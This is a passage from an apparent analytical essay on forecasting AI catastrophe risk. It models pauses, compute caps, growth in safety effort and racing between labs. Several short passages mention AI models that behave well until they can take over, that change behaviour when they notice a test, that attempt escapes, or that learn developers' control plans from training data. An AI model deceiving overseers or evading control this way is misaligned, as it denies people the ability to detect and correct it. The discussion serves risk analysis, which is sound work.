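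The timing of a delay also matters. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses don't maximize the time available at the most critical levels of capability, and recommends adjustable limits on research computing power instead. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the last three months, so a pause two years earlier would help only if safety research on weaker models still protected people from stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) similarly argues that when people called for a pause in 2023, models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

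### How much time is enough?

Amodei now thinks that slowing down would be worthwhile. In the September essay, he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. In the November sequel, he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

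Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. They think making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research. Lifland thinks Amodei believes domestic measures would probably be enough, though he acknowledges that Amodei never says so. But the third step of Amodei's plan is coordination with China. Lifland and Amodei disagree more clearly about how much time safety research needs.

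In Gan's numbers, the delay needed depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Ignoring the state hazard of the extra months, if the risk starts at 75% and S grows by 0.086 a month, lowering the risk to 1% takes a delay of nearly five years. It takes about 19 months if safety research is three times as productive, which fits Amodei's "year or two", and nine and a half years if it is half as productive. Both positions are therefore consistent with the same model, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, which would decide between them.

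Amodei's proposed waiting period looks too short by his own standard. Gould and Bostock point out that it would not provide an extra year or two, and Lifland's median of 3.5 to 5 months supports them. But Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially and would let the government block dangerous training.

The other key question is how long the United States could slow down by itself. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads its closest rival by four to eight months, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. In Gan's scenario, a year's delay would still leave a risk of about 39%. Parrack (2026) is more hopeful in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, because the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power and could use it to speed up research later. The AI Futures Project also expects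 an American slowdown to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

An international agreement could allow a much longer delay but may be harder to reach. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international restraint, though it acknowledges that political will could change dramatically. A modeler can represent this by limiting the delay to about a year in simulations without an agreement and giving the agreement its own probability.

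### Slowing down only above a threshold

People who disagree about the danger might still agree on a conditional rule, such as the thresholds IFP proposes for automated AI research. IFP hopes concrete thresholds will make compromise easier, since some of the disagreement is about how much automation can speed up AI progress. Someone who expects little speedup has less reason to oppose a limit they think no company will reach.

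A company that crossed a threshold could move its resources either to spreading the benefits of existing AI or to making further automation safer. The choice strongly affects how much good the delay does. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. Of the 45 percentage points this frees, 32 go to serving customers and only 7 to research that doesn't advance capabilities. Serving customers benefits them but probably adds little to safety knowledge.

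Safety research can also grow without any delay. Gan calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, could lower the risk from 75% to 51% without changing when any capability arrives. A model that represents policy only as months of delay would show no benefit from this policy.

### Why counting laws doesn't measure effectiveness

Two laws can have very different effects even if both bind every company. In Gan's study of competing labs, requiring each lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on capabilities research stretches the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk to 4.1%. Effectiveness, measured by cumulative hazard, is 0.45 for the safety requirement and 0.97 for the common limit, but a modeler who counted laws would score them equally. That modeler would also count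 the White House accord, although it doesn't limit speed.

Exemptions and noncompliance lower effectiveness further. If a rule removes a share e of the hazard from the companies that follow it, and those companies cause a share c of the total hazard, its overall effectiveness is

c × e

If three companies each cause a third of the hazard and one ignores the 15% cap, the cap's effectiveness falls from 0.64 to 0.43, and the risk in the five-year example rises from 10.6% to 16.7%. If the company that ignores the cap causes half of the hazard, the effectiveness is 0.32 and the risk is 19.6%. These figures assume that this company doesn't speed up when the others slow down. Gan finds that when a single lab holds back, its rivals slow down too, though by less, but other models predict that they speed up.

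Companies can also comply in name only. Amodei's waiting period would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements, each too minor to count. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), by annawang, closes this loophole by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait. The wait starts when the company files a digital fingerprint of the new version with an auditor. Until the wait ends, the company may use that version only for safety testing, but it may keep training it, so the rule would not stop progress during the wait.

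Auditors also need to know what a company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this applies even to rules that don't mention computing power, because a company could use a forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors. In the full version of the cap proposal, Dean and Larsen judge that their basic reporting system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

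Such an error matters more when the cap is strict. If the 6% means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21% for capabilities research, 40% more than the rule allows. By Gan's formula, the delay would then fall from 7.4 months to 5.2, and the cap's effectiveness from 0.47 to 0.36.

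## Deciding how much safety effort will rise with capability

A delay does more good if people use it for safety work. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, but many low estimates of AI risk assume it will grow faster as the danger becomes clearer. They assume that as AI systems become more capable, people will put enough extra work into alignment (making AI do what its developers intend), early enough and on the right problems, to keep the hazard low.

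### Who relies on the premise

Rohin Shah, who leads advanced AI alignment and safety work at Google DeepMind, has held this view for years. In an early 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah predicted that researchers would spot problems early and fix them, since no developer has a reason to want a misaligned AI. Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by longtermists, who focus on protecting the far future. Part of this optimism came from doubts about the arguments for AI risk, so a modeler can't attribute all of it to rising safety effort.

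Shah repeated the view in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, but conceded that methods developed on AIs too weak to take over must also work on AIs that could. Shah also conceded that success with current models is little evidence about superhuman ones, which will be much harder to oversee.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, held a similar position in 2019. According to *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), he saw no good evidence yet for confident pessimism, so he thought people who weren't worried then might still become worried as AI approached human level. Christiano is now much more worried. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. He also doubted that developers'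 risk assessment is mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. This directly undermines the premise, because people can't work harder on a problem they haven't noticed.

Ben Garfinkel's optimism has a different basis, so Garfinkel's review of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI doesn't support the assumption that safety effort will rise. The review, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, was written for Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the report, and was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith. Garfinkel was least convinced by the argument that AIs with many different goals would all seek power. The part that changed Garfinkel's views most was about why people might use systems they know to be misaligned.

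### Four claims in one

The premise combines four claims: effort rises, it rises faster than the difficulty, it goes to the right problems, and it arrives in time. To see what each contributes, treat the untreated hazard h in the five-year example as the hazard if safety effort stays at its first-year level. Let E be effort as a multiple of that level, and let u be the share of the extra effort that goes to the right problems. Then

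remaining hazard = h / (1 + u × (E − 1))^n

The exponent n determines how much the hazard falls as useful effort rises. Doubling useful effort halves the hazard at n = 1 but cuts it by only 29% at n = 0.5.

| Assumption | Five-year risk |
|---|---|
| Effort doubles every year and all four claims hold | 4.9% |
| Effort grows by only 50% a year | 9.3% |
| Harder problems reduce n to 0.5 | 10.8% |
| Half of the extra effort goes to the wrong problems | 7.4% |
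| Effort rises a year late | 8.7% |
| All four of these weaknesses together | 21.8% |
| Effort never rises | 28.0% |

In the second-to-last row, effort more than triples by the fifth year, but the risk is still over three quarters of what it would be if effort had stayed constant. A forecaster who shows only that companies are spending more on safety has therefore not shown that the risk will fall much.

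### Does effort rise?

Companies have a commercial reason to do more safety work as their models become more capable. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, host Rob Wiblin suggested that once models could be misused or act partly on their own, developers would need safety researchers to make their products fit to release. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah gave another reason, arguing that developers will probably be careful because human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

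Low safety effort in the early years doesn't count against this claim. Adam Gleave, a researcher AI Impacts also interviewed, thought that others weren't working on safety because it seemed premature. The economist Robin Hanson thought that about a hundred people should pay attention to the problem, and that most work would be wasted until there was a concrete design.

Developers have the weakest commercial motive to prevent the most dangerous failures. A model loses customers if it embarrasses its developer, but not if it behaves well until it can take over. Competition may also push companies to cut safety work. Shah argued in 2019 that racing is a bad trade for everyone, because a developer gains only a little more power and raises the risk of extinction. This argument holds only if developers believe in the risk, and Shah said he would worry more if they disagreed about it. Ord's argument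 depends on the least worried developer, who may not think racing is a bad trade.

A modeler cannot treat a company's promises as a minimum level of safety effort. Shah told 80,000 Hours that companies will be able to get out of public commitments if they want to, and pointed out that Anthropic had weakened the wording of its own. Shah approved of the new wording because the best safety measures change as research advances.

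### Does it rise faster than the difficulty?

Christiano argued in 2019 that early failures are weak evidence of how hard alignment is, because people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem or prove that it has no solution. Summaries of the interview disagree about how long this takes, with the Alignment Newsletter giving 10 years and Bergal giving 100. Both periods are too long for the argument to offer much reassurance in a five-year forecast. Shah replied that alignment isn't a clean problem, since nobody can state it without vague ideas such as "trying to do something", and may therefore take longer.

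The difficulty of alignment could also rise suddenly. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that people can read what a weaker system did and judge whether it was acceptable, but they have no such way to find the right answer when the system is smarter than they are. Shah replies that developers can already practice oversight and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2019, Shah expected models to become easier to understand for a while, as they learned to use the same concepts as people.

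The main hope for safety work to keep up with capability is that AI will do much of it. According to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (Wiblin 2026), all the major developers are counting on this. Christiano told Patel that no current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find a solution while they are rapidly improving.

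AI help doesn't automatically favor safety. If it doubles the speed of both safety and capabilities research, developers reach each level of capability with the same safety knowledge as before, only sooner. For E to grow faster than the difficulty, AI has to speed up safety research more than capabilities research. That may be hard if people can easily measure whether a model has become more capable but can't tell whether a safety method works on systems smarter than they are.

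### Does it go to the right problems?

In 2020, Shah identified how much safety effort will rise with capability as a likely crux. Pessimists expect developers to patch each visible failure and release the system again, while Shah expects them to fix the underlying cause. Shah cited fairness as a precedent, because a great deal of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly. The precedent is imperfect because companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime. Shah thought that was the right decision, since the benefits outweighed the harm, but the same decision about a system that might take over could be fatal.

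The 2026 record contains evidence of safety effort, but the kind of effort is unclear. For example, Anthropic's escape-blocking software makes another break-in less likely, but the models might still attempt one. Developers may need such barriers whatever else they do, so a modeler should count them as useful work against one kind of failure.

Deceptive systems would make it harder to find the right problem. Shah said in 2019 that any AI-caused extinction would almost certainly involve deception, and that it would be very surprising if nobody had caught an earlier, less harmful case. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that systems already adjust their behavior when they notice a test. People have caught deception, as Shah predicted, but they can't know how much they have missed.

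Well-meant safety effort can also be counterproductive. Shah recalled that two or three years earlier, researchers liked the idea of adding alignment research to models' training data so that the models could help with that research. Many now want to remove it, partly because a misaligned model could learn from it how developers plan to control the model. Someone who measured safety effort by the amount of such data would have counted adding it as progress.

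### Does it arrive in time?

Shah's 90% depended heavily on AI improving gradually. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, Shah's very uncertain guess was a 70% chance of doom. For both figures to hold, the probability of such a jump can be at most about 14%, because 0.14 × 70% gives the full 10% risk even if there is no risk without a jump. Someone who accepts Shah's 70% but thinks a jump has a one in three chance should put the risk at 23% or more.

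Shah stressed in the same interview that gradual progress can still be fast. AI could pass through every intermediate level in months, while hiring researchers and running long experiments takes calendar time. Christiano told Patel that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. According to *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah's team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, so some of its work could come too late on Christiano's timeline.

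Aschenbrenner (2021), in another of the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described how a warning could give alignment research more time. A rogue AI would cause a scare, people would shut it down, and governments would ban similar systems while narrower AIs helped solve alignment. Carlsmith agreed that early systems might help a great deal but thought the ban less likely than Aschenbrenner did. The AI would have to be capable enough to frighten the world into halting a profitable industry, but not capable enough to succeed, and the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow. If safety research needs many years even with AI's help, as Lifland believes, the ban would also have to last a long time.

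### Economic models of safety spending

Economists have asked how much a society would spend on safety as technology makes it richer but also puts it in more danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that existential risk can rise and then fall, because as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they will give up more of it for safety. The paper calls this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have found for pollution.

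The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If a year of life with consumption c gives a benefit of 4 − 1/c, the year's worth in consumption is that benefit divided by the value of one extra unit of consumption, which is 1/c². A year of life is then worth 3 times annual consumption at c = 1, 7 times at c = 2, and 15 times at c = 4. If the benefit is 3 + ln c instead, extra consumption loses its value more slowly, and the multiples are only 3, 3.7 and 4.4.

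Safety spending must also work well enough. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows both the rise and the fall. Let A be the level of technology and x the share of output that society consumes, with the rest going to safety. Consumption is A × x and the yearly hazard is 0.1% × A × x². Society uses the first benefit formula and values its future at 31.25 on the same scale. Choosing the best x at each level gives:

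| Technology A | Share spent on safety | Consumption | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 75% | 8 | 0.2% |
| 256 | 94% | 16 | 0.1% |

The hazard falls here because a given percentage cut in x lowers it by more than an equal percentage rise in A raises it. If the hazard were instead proportional to A²x, it would keep rising even under the best policy. An early version of *Existential Risk and Growth* likewise concludes that society can't avert an eventual catastrophe if economic scale adds too much risk and the returns to research fall too quickly.

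Both calculations assume a planner who knows the hazard and decides for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can increase total risk if policy fails badly enough or if the speed itself is dangerous. In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high, because dangerous technology already exists and stopping growth isn't safe.

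Two objections have been raised to applying this model to AI. According to a *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the model ties risk to consumption, while technological growth probably drives the most worrying risks. Without that tie, there is no strong reason to expect wealth to reduce them. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of the model, a commenter argued that fear of falling behind a rival can motivate dangerous spending however rich people are.

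The model also works on a much longer timescale than most AI forecasts. At 2% annual growth, income rises by about 8% between the first and fifth years of the five-year example. With the first benefit formula, this raises the value of a year of life only from 3 to 3.3 times annual consumption, while the untreated hazard rises sixteenfold. Wealth grows too slowly to cause a large increase in effort over five years, so any such increase would have to come from alarm about AI.

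Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much safety spending is justified from the size of the risk. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight.

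Jones estimates what a country should spend, and the estimates depend on how effective the spending is. They predict what governments will do only if governments see the risk and weigh it as consistently as Jones does. Governments accepted very large costs during the pandemic, but people were already dying by then. A company has even less reason to spend at Jones's level, because it pays for its own safety work while almost everyone protected by that work is outside the company.

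### How much effort there is now

Public data on safety effort are too poor to show a trend. The most detailed breakdown is an illustration from Larsen and Dean, not a measurement of a real company. In it, a company puts 64% of its computing power into capabilities research, 19% into serving customers, 4% into research that doesn't advance capabilities and 4% into classifiers that check for misuse. Capabilities research gets sixteen times as much computing power as other research. Larsen and Dean count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities research, so the 4% for other research would understate a company's safety work if much of that work also makes models more useful.

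Spending figures are also unreliable. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous post written with AI help, converts Jones's results into a US spending target of $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The title implies that actual spending is more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs) below the target, or under $290 million a year at the low end. The post gives the target range as 1–8% of GDP, but $1.5 trillion is only about 5%, which is a reason to check its other figures before using them.

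The evidence on staffing is mostly announcements and impressions. In 2026, Anthropic moved two groups, of roughly 150 and 100 people, to security and safety work. This shows effort rising at one company, but we can't calculate a growth rate without totals for safety and capabilities staff. Also, not all security and privacy work is alignment work. In BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*, the researcher Owain Evans says that "a lot less" goes into safety than into making AI powerful, but gives no figure. Outside scrutiny can be very limited. AI Lab Watch, Shah's favorite scorecard of companies' safety practices, was the work of one person, perhaps half-time.

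A modeler also has to decide whether to measure safety effort as a total or as a share. If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, safety research with a constant 4% share grows sixteenfold in two years, and capabilities research grows just as much. The premise that safety effort rises with capability then seems to hold for the total, even though the share hasn't changed. The total is the better measure of E because it determines how much research people can do, but a modeler who uses it also has to let the difficulty rise with capability.

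Regular audited disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose would show whether the share rises after an incident, which would test the premise more directly than another opinion survey. In AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Shah and Christiano said that seeing how institutions handle comparable problems could change their minds.

### Enter the effort once

The safest rule is to put safety effort into the model in one place, as a stated function of time and perceived danger. A simple version is

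E = (1 + g)^(t − 1) × (1 + k × Δp)

where t is the year, g is the growth that would happen anyway for commercial reasons, Δp is the rise in perceived danger since the first year in percentage points, and k is how strongly people react to each point. Suppose g is 10%, k is 0.5 and n is 0.5, all the extra effort goes to the right problems, and people judge the danger by the untreated hazard. The five-year risk is 12.1% if they see all of the rise in danger, 14.8% if they see half of it and 24.4% if they see none. Commercial growth alone therefore removes only 3.6 of the 28.0 percentage points, and nearly all the rest of the benefit depends on people noticing the danger.

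Before adding this function, the modeler has to check whether the starting hazard already includes the expected safety effort. Shah's 10% risk estimate does, because Shah assumes ordinary AI researchers will respond to problems as they appear. In the five-year example, doubling effort every year with n = 1 and u = 1 keeps the hazard at 1% and gives a risk of 4.9%. A modeler who took that 1% from an expert, assumed it excluded safety effort and applied the same doubling again would get 1.9%.

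The same applies to regulation. If a law makes companies do more safety research, the modeler can count that research in E or in the response r, but not in both. One workable division is to let r cover limits on what companies may train or release and let E cover all safety research, including research that the law requires. The remaining hazard is then

h × (1 − e × r) / (1 + u × (E − 1))^n

A delay needs no separate reduction in hazard for the safety research done during it, because that research is already in E.

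## Including reactions that raise risk

In the five-year example so far, a response has lowered the hazard or, at worst, done nothing. But signs of danger can also make people speed up, because an AI that looks dangerous usually looks powerful too. To represent this, keep the linear rule with accurate perception and no lag, and change only what the response does. Caution leaves a hazard of h × (1 − 0.8 × r). A racing response leaves

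h × (1 + 0.5 × r)

so at full strength it makes a year half as dangerous again.

| Year | Untreated hazard | r | Hazard with caution | Hazard with racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.92% | 1.05% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.2 | 1.68% | 2.20% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.4 | 2.72% | 4.80% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.8 | 2.88% | 11.20% |
| 5 | 16% | 1 | 3.20% | 24.00% |
| **Five-year risk** | **28.0%** | | **10.9%** | **37.8%** |

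A forecaster who gives racing a 30% chance gets 0.3 × 37.8% + 0.7 × 10.9% = 19.0%. Another forecaster, who is certain that people will be cautious but doubts how much caution achieves, might halve its estimated effectiveness from 0.8 to 0.4 and get 19.7%. A 30% chance that people race instead of being cautious therefore raises the forecast about as much as halving the effectiveness of caution.

If the chance of racing is above about 64%, the average risk is higher than the 28.0% with no reaction. Better tests would then raise the average risk, because people who didn't see the danger wouldn't react to it.

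### Why rivals speed up

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

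Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × enmity more to it than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ / (n × enmity), up to a maximum of 1

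With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1.5, each team chooses s = 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%.

Information raises the risk. If all capabilities are public, the leader knows how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead, which is nearly all of it when the second team is close behind. With μ = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
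|---|---|---|---|
| Two, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Having no information is the safest case in every row, though public information is slightly safer than private information in the last. This complicates models in which published capability scores trigger caution, because developers can also use those scores to judge how close the race is.

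The result depends on each team choosing its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can instead speed up or stop at any time, and hiding capabilities makes restraint harder because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In Gan's model of competing labs, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. In practice, though, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

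The level of danger can affect whether firms race or hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, the firms race, and when it is high, constant racing is no longer in their interest. In between, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A modeler could assume racing at low perceived danger and caution at high perceived danger, and assign a probability to each in the middle. This works only if firms see the hazard, and they may distrust a rival's warning about it, as *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes.

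Gan's numbers suggest that the prize for arriving first drives most of the racing. At the assumed racing speed, each extra month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each lab's neglect of the risk it imposes on others would together justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075, and the prize has to account for the rest. But Gan assumed that labs put half of their computing power into capabilities research and then worked out how strong the contest must be, so the prize's role is inferred from the assumed racing rather than measured.

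### Evidence that people race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

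Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%. The other player's behavior seemed to matter more. In the fullest analysis, a rival's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round, and players who were behind tended to take more risks. This suggests that a modeled racing response should depend on rivals' behavior as well as on perceived danger. The evidence is limited because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing. It is also limited because the setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

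Fear of falling behind has made the Trump administration wary of regulation, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* gives the atomic bomb and the space race as the clearest cases of one country's project provoking another's. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify, though one contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could make relations more stable.

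The same actor can respond to perceived risk in ways that raise it and in ways that lower it. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argued that AI would soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and that the United States and its allies therefore had to stay ahead of China. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticized this as dogmatic. Six months later, Anthropic postponed training its next model. A modeler who assumes that each company only raises or only lowers risk would miss one of these responses.

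Racing also depends on what people believe they would win. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer. If more developers agreed, they would be less likely to race, even without any new rule.

### The investment wake-up

Signs of AI's power attract money as well as rivals. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, which Open Philanthropy published, has a "wake-up" when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Investment then grows faster:

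| Input | Before the wake-up | After it |
|---|---|---|
| People and equipment in hardware research | About 4% a year | About 17% a year |
| People in software research | About 20% a year | About 25% a year |

The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run also triples every year until it reaches a cap. Davidson based these rates partly on a rough reading of historical data, such as data on US defense and space research after the Second World War.

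The wake-up is a response function with a threshold, but it raises risk. The model has no similar threshold at which governments react to the danger. A disaster could also increase investment if, as *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests, people conclude that they need more AI to make society resilient.

A wake-up makes the hazard grow faster, which has a different effect from raising each year's hazard by a fixed share. In the five-year example, suppose a wake-up after the second year makes the hazard double every eight months instead of every twelve. The last three hazards become 5.7%, 16% and 45%, and the five-year risk rises from 28.0% to 57.9%. But the hazard reaches 16% a year earlier, and the risk through that year is 23.1%, compared with 28.0% without the wake-up. As with a delay, this comparison is misleading without the safety research that people could have done in the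 extra year.

Investors may already have reacted, judging by how much Anthropic raised on the stock market in November 2026. A modeler starting from that date should check whether the untreated hazard already includes the faster growth before adding it.

### Rushing to beat a rule

An expected rule can bring forward the activity it is meant to limit. Climate economists call this the *green paradox*. Owners of fossil fuels who expect restrictions sell more before the restrictions begin. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, studied a US climate bill that Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. Oil futures prices fell when the bill's odds rose in prediction markets, and they estimate that passing the bill would have raised global oil consumption at the time by 2–4%.

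*Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) found a similar effect on coal. Preparing for the bill may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide to emissions by April 2010, even though the Senate never passed it. This is a tiny amount compared with annual world emissions of around 40 billion tonnes.

Investment seems to respond in the opposite direction. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, estimate that climate policies reduced listed oil and gas companies' investment by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. They present this as evidence against the green paradox, but it is compatible with Norman and Schlenker's result. A company can speed up sales of the oil it has already found and still decide against a new field that would take decades to pay off. By analogy, an AI company expecting strict rules might use its existing chips more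 heavily and order fewer new ones.

The evidence about land is more direct. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners may not damage the habitat of an endangered species living on their land, but they may clear suitable habitat before the species arrives. In the mid-1990s, hosting one colony of red-cockaded woodpeckers could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) compared over 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. For a 50-year-old stand of pine, the probability of logging was 44.1% with no woodpeckers nearby and 50.9% with many. The paper estimates that owners cleared 5,000 to 15,000 acres to avoid the law, enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies.

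The law also protected land where the birds already lived, and Lueck and Michael couldn't tell whether its overall effect was good or bad. They also recount that when North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners rushed to drain 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months.

In these cases, people gained by acting before the rule applied to them. AI rules could create the same incentive. If a waiting period covered only models trained after a certain date, a company would have a reason to finish a model before then. However, the public record from 2022 to 2026 contains no clear case of a developer speeding up to beat a law. Anthropic instead delayed training, and Amodei announced the delay while proposing new laws. One reason for the lack of cases may be that the leading developers were already moving about as fast as they could, whereas a landowner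 can log a forest decades early. Developers could still release a model sooner by cutting its testing short.

Suppose everyone in the five-year example expects a full-strength law at the start of the fourth year, and developers rush ahead of it, raising the third year's hazard from 4% to 6%. If the law takes effect, the rush raises the five-year risk from 11.3% to 13.1%, which removes only a small part of the law's benefit. If the law fails, the rush raises the risk from 28.0% to 29.5%. With these numbers, proposing the law lowers the average risk if its chance of passing is more than about 9%.

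### Rules that do more harm than good

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. In 2019, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to use less electricity, causing over 1,200 additional deaths during cold weather in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. They concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

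This is good evidence that caution can kill people, but it doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. The deaths the shutdown caused should be compared with the harm from any later accidents it prevented, which nobody can observe, rather than with the deaths from the accident that had already happened.

The case for precaution is stronger when the possible disaster is much worse than the cost of preventing it. Suppose five years of full-strength regulation cost 1% as much as a catastrophe. In the five-year example, this regulation lowers the risk from 28.0% to 6.1%, a benefit worth 21.9% of a catastrophe. If every hazard is a hundred times smaller, the benefit is only about 0.25% of a catastrophe, and the regulation is an overreaction. But someone unsure which hazards are right should still accept the cost if the original ones have at least a 3.5% chance of being correct.

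This argument assumes that the regulation can't cause a catastrophe. The argument fails if strict rules in one country let a much less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. A modeler should therefore record ordinary harms, such as delayed medicines, separately from the hazard, and raise the hazard only if an overreaction makes catastrophe more likely.

### Bolder use and stored-up computing power

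*Risk compensation* means that people take more risks when they feel safer. In 1975, for example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers of safer cars drove more dangerously. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* contains a similar effect, because a lower hazard makes racing easier to sustain. A technique that made AI safer could therefore start a race that fear of disaster had prevented.

To include compensation in the five-year example, let caution reduce the hazard as before, but let people use AI up to 50% more boldly as the response strengthens:

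h × (1 − 0.8 × r) × (1 + 0.5 × r)

The five-year risk is 14.1%, compared with 10.9% without compensation. People would have to take five times as much risk to cancel a full-strength response. If the safety measures only *seem* to work, the factor 1 − 0.8 × r disappears but the bolder use remains, and the risk is 37.8%, the same as with racing.

A pause can have a delayed effect of its own if companies keep buying chips. In Gan's model, a lab's computing power keeps growing during a pause, so after a year the lab has four times as much and can do research twice as fast. The length T of the dangerous period, in months, then satisfies

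2 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

This gives T = 11.2 months instead of 18. The year's pause therefore delays the end of the period by only 5.2 months.

Safety research continues during the pause, so the pause still lowers the risk in this model. But most of the hazard comes near the end, when researchers are only about five months ahead of where they would have been without a pause. At Gan's rate of safety research, a five-month lead cuts the hazard at the final level of capability by 36%, whereas a full year's lead would cut it by 64%. A rule that also limited chip purchases would preserve more of the delay, so a modeler should check whether a pause limits chip purchases or only chip use.

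### Does the direction last?

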